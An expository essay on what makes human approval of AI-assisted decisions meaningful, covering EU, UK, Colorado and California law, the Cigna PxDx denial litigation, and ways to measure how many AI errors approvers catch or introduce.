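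In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign them. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

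The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, and this amounted to profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. As for the effect on the person, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court of Justice concluded that producing the score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

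The Court's main reason was that any other reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court closed the gap by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had the information. A referee who signs an AI's draft has the lender's problem of not knowing how the result was produced.

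A preparer in SCHUFA's position must therefore qualify for one of the three exceptions and answer questions about its method. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court explained what such an answer requires. A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the assessor had actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

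The Court did not define "strongly", and how often the approver agrees with the preparer is a poor measure of it. If a tool is right in 97% of files, an official who checks every file and catches every error will agree with it 97% of the time, and a colleague who signs everything will agree 100% of the time. These rates are nearly the same, although only the first official is making decisions, so a court would have to find out what each official looked at besides the tool's output.

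The judgment also does not cover every company that makes decision software. SCHUFA held the data and sold scores on its own account. When a vendor instead licenses a tool that an agency runs on its own files, the agency usually remains in charge. Hennis (2026) argues in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the duty under Article 22 stays with whichever organisation decides about the person, whoever built the model. This is sound advice for buyers, who cannot contract the duty away. After the SCHUFA case, however, the organisation that produced the score may count as the one that decides.

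### More than a symbolic act

European data protection authorities warned in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. According to their guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola took this question to court in Amsterdam. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. It said that staff in a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a district court accepted this as real human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before deactivating their accounts. The court concluded that the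 review was not much more than a purely symbolic act. In the Ola case, the district court had earlier treated automatic deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

The appeal judges' reasoning is useful to anyone designing a review because it does not require proof that a reviewer was inattentive. Uber, unlike the drivers, knew who its reviewers were and what they had looked at, so it lost when it failed to provide those details. A driver's own account might also have been the only evidence that did not come from the software. A reviewer in Kraków can see that a trip took a strange route, but may need the driver to tell her that the road was closed.

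In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar deactivations. The French regulator, CNIL, received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers and summarises the outcome in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Hennis reports that the authority also penalised Uber for failing to tell drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

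Despite its size, the fine is a weaker guide for approvers than the 2023 ruling. In the case that led to the fine, nobody had reviewed anything, so the authority did not need to decide how good a review must be.

The UK changed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The UK restricts solely automated decisions less than the EU does. A British organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records.

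The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that a reviewer should take an active part, weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of other factors. She also needs the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An asylum official who read only the AI's summary of an interview would not meet this standard, however carefully she considered it, because the input data was the transcript.

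### The exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and asylum. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

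These duties concern whether someone can intervene, and they do not generally require a person to approve each decision. An agency could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act with a supervisor who watches the system as a whole and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody looked at a particular claim.

The Act originally said these high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. An organisation planning a system should therefore check the date in the amended text.

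Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk category even though Annex III lists their use. One ground is that the system performs only "a preparatory task" for a later assessment. Under the Act's recitals, such tasks include indexing, searching, text processing and translating documents, and should have very little impact on the later assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, or one that poses a significant risk of harm, including by materially influencing the outcome.

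In theory, the exemption fits the SCHUFA reasoning well. A credit score is profiling, so its provider could never claim the exemption, and the reference to material influence resembles the Court's concern with how lenders use a score. Summaries are a harder case. Suppose an agency in an EU country buys a tool that condenses the transcripts of benefit appeals. Its provider classes it as text processing, documents that assessment as the Act requires, and sells it as exempt. The tool then leaves out a worker's explanation that her manager sent the new rota to an old phone number, and she loses her appeal.

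The tool influenced the outcome, so the exemption should not have applied. But the provider decides whether the exemption applies before selling the tool, based on its intended purpose, and the omission is discovered only if someone later opens the transcript. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the Court could rely on evidence of how lenders behaved once they had the score.

Article 22 probably would not help the worker either. A low credit score points to a refusal, while a summary without a recommendation leaves the official to reach her own conclusion. A court could reasonably find that she decided the appeal herself, although on incomplete evidence. Both rules deal better with a preparer that recommends an answer than with one that determines the answer by leaving out evidence. An agency can protect itself by treating a tool as high-risk whenever officials read its output instead of the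 source record.

### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado's law, SB 26-189, presumes that AI influenced a decision until the organisation shows otherwise. It covers technology that makes, guides or assists important decisions about people in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and insurance. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the output must "materially influence" the decision for the law to apply, so trivial or clerical uses do not count.

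The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules in November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the result. The organisation can rebut this with evidence that the person who decided

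- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to carry out her own review;
- had the expertise to carry it out.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the scores. She can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review, but she cannot if she simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

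This test is demanding, and better than counting signatures. But evidence that she reviewed other information does not rule out that the score influenced her. In Thomas Dratsch's experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled even radiologists who had the mammogram in front of them. The hiring manager could interview every candidate properly and still favor the one with the highest score because of the score.

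An August draft of the rules, Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), came closer to this problem by addressing whether the decision-maker had seen the primary evidence or only the output. The draft offered two possible standards. Under one of them, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employer could rebut the presumption with a judgement that the decision-maker had recorded before seeing the output. Such a record would show what she thought without the AI, but not whether she kept to that judgement afterwards. Some participants in the heart-sound experiment did not keep to their initial judgements.

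The adopted rules also count it as evidence if the organisation "made a decision that was not consistent" with the AI's output. This deserves little weight, because a person can change a result without considering the evidence. The Secretary of Agriculture's opponents said he had done so when he changed the stockyard rates. An employer that wants a good record might encourage managers to reject a few highly scored candidates, which would be unfair to those candidates if the scores were right.

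If the employer rebuts the presumption, the law doesn't cover that use of the tool. If it can't, it must give a rejected candidate a disclosure within 30 days explaining the part the tool played. If she asks for a human review, the employer has to confirm it within 10 days and finish it within 45, and AI may not assist the reviewer. An employer can therefore choose between a real review at the start and one on request, and the second could cost less if few candidates ask.

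It is not clear when the law will be enforced. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reports that the rules are not yet final and that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to fix a violation. The Attorney General's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce complains that this promise is not binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan for (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

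### Corroboration before a dismissal

California's SB 947 covers workers whom an employer disciplines or dismisses with the help of an automated system. It was signed on 30 September 2026 and becomes operative on 1 July 2027. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it the No Robo Bosses Act. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) has the full text.

An employer may not rely solely on such a system. If it relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The reviewer can therefore veto the output, a power that the nurses who refused to sign the newborn's discharge did not have.

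The weakness of the corroboration requirement is that the reviewer may rely on the "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system) instead of personnel files, managers' evaluations or witness interviews. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes. The reviewer checks the scanner log, sees the idle time and confirms the output. But the scanner had a flat battery, and the worker spent the time loading a lorry by hand. The Act does not require the reviewer to ask the worker's colleagues, any of whom could have explained this.

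According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The final Act omits those words, and it does not specify how much time the reviewer needs or what she should know about the system.

The final Act is stronger on proof. Once a worker's case establishes that the employer used an automated system, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The worker also receives a written notice that says a human corroborated the output and gives the name or number of someone to contact, and she can request a description of her own data. She may then discover the 90 minutes and explain them, but by then she has lost her job, and the Act gives her no right to a second review. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses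 Act* (2026) quotes law professor Robin Feldman as observing that workers cannot sue under the Act. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

California's privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, contain a different test, which Zweifel-Keegan describes in three parts. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it with any other relevant information, and be entitled to decide differently as a result. The warehouse reviewer might pass SB 947's test but fail this one if she ignored relevant information outside the log.

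### Refusals of medical treatment

Some American states go further in health insurance and name the profession of the person who must decide. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may refuse, delay or change treatment on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

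Both laws cover only refusals, so an insurer can let software approve treatment by itself. This makes sense because a wrongful refusal may harm a patient much more than an unnecessary scan would. It also reserves doctors' time for cases where their judgement could change the outcome, which few general laws on automated decisions do.

A medical licence shows that a reviewer is able to assess a case, but she may still sign the decision without assessing it. Doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly signed batches of denials without opening the patients' files. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that overseeing medical AI requires independence as well as competence, and a doctor whose employer expects hundreds of denials a day is competent but lacks independence.

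### The tests side by side

The laws set similar requirements for an approver but differ in which ones they omit. In the table, "not specified" means that the law or guidance sets no express requirement, though a court might still consider the point.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Time | Independent evidence | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with guidelines and Dutch rulings | To change the decision | Yes; Uber lost partly for not showing it | Not specified | All relevant data | In practice, the organisation |
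| UK Act and regulator's guidance | To go against the system | Yes, in the guidance | Not specified | All input data and other factors | In practice, the organisation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To override or stop the system | Competence and training | "Necessary support" | Not specified | The provider shows that the design complies |
| Colorado rules | To conduct her own review | Subject expertise | Reasonably necessary time | Substantial information besides the output | The organisation, once someone has seen the output |
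| California privacy rules | To make or change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | Not specified | Any other relevant information | No presumption like Colorado's |
| California SB 947 | Employer can't use output she rejects | Not specified | Not specified | Optional; the system's own data is enough | The employer, once use of a system is established |
| California SB 1120 | Only the clinician may refuse | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Not specified | Medical history and individual circumstances | No presumption like Colorado's |

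Only Colorado's rules expressly require that the reviewer have enough time. This is a serious omission in the other laws, because the disability examiner could have every other quality in the table and still, without enough time, miss the pattern of the cleaner's flare-ups. An organisation subject to several of these laws would do well to use Colorado's list for all its reviews and add the Amsterdam judges' point about hearing from the person affected.

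### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks laws like these may do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that relied on human oversight and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, since they tend to defer to algorithms and override them at the wrong times. Green argues that the policies then make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can add a reviewer to defend a tool whose poor record would otherwise make it indefensible, and when the tool fails, the agency and its vendor can blame the reviewer.

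The law's structure supports the second criticism. Under Article 22 and the Colorado rules, a human review that passes the test removes protections that the person affected would otherwise have had. In 2019, Ben Wagner called this danger "quasi-automation", in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism", as quoted by SmarterArticles, and the rules for automated decisions cease to apply. A power to override may mean little. Amazon's lawyer, for example, wrote in 2018 that a system tracking warehouse workers' productivity automatically generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors, and the company later answered critics by pointing out that supervisors could override it.

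Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it.

Defenders of oversight laws reasonably reply that a law can demand a review without taking the organisation's word for it. Uber had reviewers but lost its case because it could not show that they were competent. The Colorado rules and SB 947 put the burden of proof on the organisation in advance. Without such a law, an employer could dismiss the warehouse worker on the system's recommendation alone, with no reviewer whose work she or a regulator could question. The evidence from medicine is also less bleak than Green's account of human ability. The second readers in Strasbourg, for example, corrected far more mammogram readings than they made worse.

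The reply rebuts the claim that requiring a human is worthless, but it does not fully answer the worry about legitimacy. An organisation can prove that its approver had the time, authority, expertise and records without knowing whether she catches any errors. The radiologists who missed most of the cancers the AI had missed would pass every test in the table. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works is therefore the part of the argument that lawmakers should adopt. None of the laws in the table expressly requires an organisation to find out how many of the preparer's errors its approvers correct, or how many correct recommendations they wrongly change.

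## Measuring what an approver adds

An organisation can use three numbers to work out whether its approvers make decisions more accurate: how often the preparer is wrong, how many of those errors the approvers correct, and how many correct recommendations they change to wrong ones. Case-management software also makes it simple to log how often staff change a draft and how long they spend on it, but both figures are easy to misread.

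### The final error rate

Let *e* be the preparer's error rate, *c* the approver's catch rate and *f* her false override rate. Some of the decisions that are wrong after she has finished are errors she missed, and these make up a share e(1 − c) of all files. The rest are correct recommendations that she changed for the worse, a share (1 − e)f. Together they give

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

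The figures in this table are invented.

| Preparer's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors corrected in 10,000 files | Correct results spoiled in 10,000 files | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 200 | 190 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 400 | 95 | about 2% |
| 1% | 40% | 2% | 40 | 198 | about 2.6% |

The approver in the top row changes 390 files, but this leaves only ten fewer wrong decisions than the AI would have made alone. A better approver with the same AI removes more than half of the errors. The bottom row shows the first approver after the agency has bought a more accurate tool. She now makes the results worse than they would be with no approver.

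The approver improves on the AI only if the final error rate is lower than the AI's own error rate, *e*. This happens when *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*, where *c* is the share of the AI's errors she catches and *f* is the share of its correct decisions she wrongly overrides. She breaks even when *e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*). With a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%, that is about 4.8%, so she helps if the AI is wrong more often than that and does harm if it is wrong less often. The second readers in the Strasbourg mammography experiment, who caught 48% of errors and wrongly changed 5% of correct readings, would break even at roughly 10%.

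An agency has to measure an approver's rates again each time the tool changes, because the rates may change too. She may look less carefully once errors become rare, or she may defer to the tool more and spoil fewer correct results.

The formula also counts every error equally. In the bottom row, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 198. Her review would still be worthwhile if the errors she corrects were on average more than five times as harmful as those she introduces. That could be true if she mostly corrects wrongful refusals of urgent treatment and the errors she introduces are mostly requests for an unnecessary form.

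Doing better than the AI is also only one possible standard. Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the heart-sound experiment with a failing AI, suggest that oversight might count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person would alone. Their participants never met both standards. They did worse than the AI while it was reliable. Once it was failing, they did better than the AI but worse than people who judged the same sounds without it. An agency that compares its approvers only with the tool could therefore miss that they would be more accurate without it.

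In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants were right 81.45% of the time. By the formula, the participants must have changed 9.5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones if they caught none of its errors, and 20.6% if they caught all of them.

### What an override rate hides

An override rate is the share of files in which the approver changes the AI's recommendation. Suppose two approvers each change 3% of recommendations. The first works with an AI that is wrong in 3% of files, and she corrects every error, so her final error rate is zero. The second works with an AI that is wrong in 10% of files, and he corrects only three in ten of its errors, so his final error rate is 7%. A third approver could also have a 3% override rate by changing only correct recommendations.

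A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since the tool may have improved or the approvers may have stopped looking. If several approvers receive files at random and one changes 0.1% while the others change about 3%, a manager has good reason to ask why, but she can't tell from these rates who is right.

Examining the overrides is much more useful than counting them. Whether an approver helps depends on whether ec is larger than (1 − e)f, and both quantities concern only files that she changed. Suppose she changes 300 files out of 10,000. The agency gives these to experienced officials, without telling them which answer came from the AI, and they find that she was right in 200 and the AI in 100. Approval has then removed 100 wrong decisions, and the agency has learned this by checking 3% of the files. (If some of her changes replace one wrong answer with another, they leave the total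 as it was.)

This check does not show what she missed. The 200 errors she corrected could have been nearly all of the AI's errors or a tenth of them. To find out, the agency has to look at files she did not change.

### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a mistake put into a case file to test whether the approver notices it. An agency might copy a closed case whose correct outcome is not in doubt, alter or delete a fact in the AI's draft, and add the file to the approver's ordinary queue. Because the case is closed, no claimant is harmed if the approver misses the error. The queue should also contain unaltered copies with correct recommendations, because otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

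Suppose the approvers catch 24 of 60 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 29% to 53%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and approvers override 2% of its correct decisions, they must catch 38% of its errors to correct as many as they introduce. The interval includes 38%, so the agency does not know whether the approvers help. If it planted 240 errors and they caught 96, the interval would narrow to between 34% and 46%, which still includes 38%.

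If every tenth file contains a planted error, approvers will soon be more alert than they are in ordinary work, and the measured catch rate will be too high. If only one file in 200 does, an approver who handles 50 files a day would need 240 working days to see 60 planted errors. An agency can get a result sooner by pooling a whole team's results, but it should not use the same test to rank the members, because an approver who catches four out of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 17% to 69%.

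The overall rate also depends on which errors the testers chose. Suppose the team caught 16 of 20 contradictions within the draft, seven of 20 false statements that the approver could look up, and one of 20 omissions. The total is still 24 out of 60. But if four fifths of the AI's real errors are omissions, and the rest are split equally between the other two types, the team would catch only about 16% of them. With the same 5% and 2% as before, the final error rate would be 6.1%, because the approvers would introduce more errors than they removed.

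An agency should record how often approvers catch each type of error and weight those rates by how often the AI makes that type. The sample for each type will be small, so the rates will be imprecise (catching one error in 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of up to 24%). Testers also cannot plant types of error they have not thought of. Reusing the AI's real mistakes helps with this, but only mistakes that somebody noticed can be reused.

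Staff should know that the agency plants errors, but not where. If missing one leads to a reprimand, approvers have a reason to learn what planted errors look like and search for those.

### Repeating decisions blind

To find unplanned errors, the agency can have a second official decide a random sample of real cases again. She works from the source record without seeing the AI's draft or the first decision. Where the two decisions differ, a third official decides who was right.

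Suppose this is done for 400 files, and the AI turns out to have been wrong in 20 and right in 380. The approvers had corrected eight of the 20 errors but replaced eight of the 380 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. That left 20 wrong decisions, the same number as the AI would have made alone, although they affected partly different people. The exercise gives estimates, from real work, of how often the AI is wrong, how often approvers correct its errors, and how often they overturn correct recommendations.

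However, it takes a lot of time. Reading the hotel cleaner's 600 pages of medical records took ten hours, and 400 such files would take one person about two years. The sample is also too small to give a good estimate of the catch rate when errors are rare, because at an error rate of 1% it would contain about four errors. An agency can combine the methods, using blind repetition to estimate how often the AI is wrong and planted errors to estimate what share of its mistakes approvers catch.

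Two people can agree and both be wrong. If both overlook the same entry in a long record, the file does not go to the third official and counts as correct. If they disagree, the cause may be a difference of judgement that more care would not remove. Since both work from the same record, neither will discover a specialist's report that never reached the agency.

An organisation that relies on appeals to expose errors instead may miss many of them, because appeals test only the decisions people challenge. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the chair of a US House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, wrote to the insurer Cigna in May 2023 that a high rate of successful appeals suggested policyholders were paying for care it should have covered. Successful appeals do show that some refusals were wrong, but Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against this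 type of refusal. If four fifths of those appeals succeeded, to take an invented figure, 4% of all the refusals would be known errors and 95% would remain unexamined.

### The Cigna reviews

Cigna's refusals came from a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023 from internal documents and interviews with former staff. It was a set of rules rather than a learning system. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and software flagged any claim in which the two did not match. Company doctors signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

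Cigna disputes this account and told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a statement that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for relatively low-cost procedures. Its lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the 1.2-second figure was inaccurate and would not support the patients' legal claims anyway. They said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

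The argument has support besides the disputed average. According to the scorecards ProPublica saw, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Review time can disprove a claim about what the approver did. Nobody reads a patient's medical record in ten seconds, so if the scorecard is accurate, that doctor did not read the records before most of her refusals. An average is weaker evidence about any single case, so a patient who wants to know whether a doctor read her file needs the log for that file. For example, doctors could average 1.2 seconds per claim by spending five minutes on about one claim in 300 and a fifth of a second on each of the others.

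A decision can be correct even if the review was short. If a plan covers a test only for certain conditions, and the claim lists none of them, a reviewer may need only a glance to refuse it correctly. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse.

It can be hard to say which refusals were errors. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer finally found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. If Cigna had measured its error rate by asking its own doctors to review refusals, it might well have counted this one as correct.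 An organisation that tests its approvers should get some of the correct answers from people who do not apply its own list.

A long review isn't necessarily a careful one either. The approver may have left the file open while she answered the phone, or looked in the right place without seeing the problem, as the mammogram readers did when they looked at images with cancers that the AI had missed. A time log is best used to check whether she spent the minimum time needed. If the required checks take 21 minutes and she signed after three, she did not do them all. If she signed after 25, we know only that she had enough time to do them.

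Review time becomes even less informative when managers make it a target. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for refusal. She says the files increasingly contained errors such as the wrong body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction avoided an almost certain refusal. Day cleared fewer cases than many of her colleagues, and says that in late 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job. She performed poorly on speed, but might have been one of the best if judged by errors caught. A minimum review time would create a different incentive, because staff could meet it by leaving files open.

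### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case continue. The patients' plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd wrote that Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button", which conflicted with the plans' plain language. He added that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly could not "even provide oversight for the algorithm".

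At that stage a judge must assume that the patients' allegations are true, so this was not a finding that the reviews took 1.2 seconds. He found that three of the six named patients had not gone through PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duties under the federal law on workplace benefit plans and broke California's law on unfair competition. One more patient left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) filed on 24 August, both sides asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the two patients can represent everyone whose claims Cigna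 refused this way. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. As of 24 August, the California case had not reached trial, and nobody had yet proved in it how long the doctors spent or what they looked at.

### Accuracy without answerability

Judge Drozd dismissed the patients' direct claim for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna, this was because they could not show that their plans required it to cover the services. But he let them pursue the complaint that no doctor had really decided their claims. Cigna could have been entitled to refuse a claim and still have broken a promise about who would make that decision.

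Approvers can also improve results without making a real decision. Suppose a clerk had tossed a coin for each of Michigan's nearly 40,000 automated fraud accusations, 93% of which were wrong, and cancelled the accusation on heads. She would have cleared about 18,600 innocent people and let off about 1,400 guilty ones. Her catch rate would have been 50%, and the share of wrong results would have fallen from 93% to 50%. But she could not have given any of those people a reason for the outcome, and those whose coin came up tails would have been right to be furious.

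An approver can also be fully answerable while adding almost nothing to accuracy. The approver who lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.9% may read every file, form her own view and be able to explain each decision to the person affected. If the tool improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same conscientious work will result in 158 more wrong decisions per 10,000 files than the tool would make alone. An agency might still want her there because claimants are owed a person who can explain the decision, but it should know how many errors her review adds and look for a way to provide the explanation without them.

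Answerability has to be measured separately, since neither the error rate nor the time log shows whether an approver can explain her decisions. A supervisor could pick a few of last week's files at random and ask the approver why she decided as she did and where the evidence is in the source record. An approver who can only read out the AI's draft fails this test, even if all her decisions were correct.

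## Changing the arrangement so that the approver can answer for it

An approver who can only repeat the AI's draft will not do much better by trying harder. She may need the evidence behind the draft, more time or the power to refuse, which only her employer can give her. If no amount of help would let her check every case, the employer can change what it asks her to promise.

### Links to the source record

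The easiest change is often to link each statement in the draft to its source passage, which takes some engineering. The approver then has time to check each statement that matters, as the examiner in the disability claim did with page references, and so can meet the knowledge condition for everything the draft asserts.

Links don't reveal evidence that the AI omitted, and a citation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. An employer that adds links without adding time to open them also mostly makes the examiner easier to blame. If she missed the error about the painkillers when the page reference was on her screen, people will ask why she didn't click on it, even if her manager had given her three minutes for the file.

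### An opinion before the AI's

If the approver has the source record, she can form her own view before she sees the draft. This meets the knowledge condition more fully than links do, because she starts from the evidence and may notice something the draft leaves out.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study that supports this order. Orson Xu and colleagues gave nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, explanations help laypeople overall when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, although they make its errors harder to catch. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice and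 explained it convincingly. But physicians who saw the AI's recommendation before judging the case themselves deferred to it more, especially when it came with an explanation.

However, some of the less experienced participants in the heart-sound experiment gave a correct first opinion, then dropped it when the AI disagreed. An employer can guard against this by having a colleague who has seen neither opinion decide the case when the approver's recorded opinion differs from the AI's.

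Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's may also protect the approver. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) cites a study in which people judged a radiologist accused of malpractice. About 75% sided against the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

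An official who has to record her own view before seeing the AI's summary does most of the work the AI was supposed to save. In the Home Office pilot, that work came to about 23 minutes for each asylum transcript. If the software withheld the summary in only a random tenth of cases until the official had recorded a view, the average time per case would rise by a little over two minutes. The office would also learn how often its staff and its tool disagree. In the other nine tenths of cases, the official would still see the summary first.

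An approver who has only the case file can't form a first opinion at all.

### Warnings and nudges

A nudge is a small change to what people see that leaves their choices open, such as a reminder to look for contrary evidence. The June 2026 trial of behavioural nudges tested this approach with 72 physicians making diagnoses with a language model. Even a very effective nudge can only help people make better use of the evidence they already have, and can't supply evidence they lack.

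General warnings are easy to add, but staff probably stop noticing a banner that appears on every file. They should pay more attention to a warning that appears only on doubtful files. Xu wants medical AI to show clearly when people should not rely heavily on an answer. But approvers may take the absence of a warning as reassurance, as the mammogram readers seem to have done when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

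Suppose 10,000 files contain 500 errors, and a tool puts warnings on 1,000 files that contain 300 of them. Before the warnings, approvers caught 200 of the errors, 40% in both marked and unmarked files. With the warnings, they catch 60% of the errors in the marked files (180) but only 10% in the rest (20), because they now skim those. They still catch 200 in total, but an office that looked only at the marked files would think the warnings had worked very well. The office should plant errors in unmarked files too, and repeat the test after a few months, when the warnings are no longer new.

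Warnings can also protect the employer. If a hospital tells its doctors to check everything carefully but schedules only 30 seconds for each note, the warning mainly helps the hospital defend itself after a mistake.

### Time to check and freedom to refuse

A cap on caseload helps the approver meet the knowledge condition by giving her time to learn what she is assumed to know when she signs. The examiner in the disability claim needed 31 minutes for the checks her agency could reasonably ask of her. With seven hours a day for files, she can do 13. If 130 claims arrive each day, the agency needs ten examiners, but it would need only seven if it allowed 20 minutes a file. The proper checks therefore cost three more salaries, and an agency that won't pay for them should stop telling claimants that someone does those checks.

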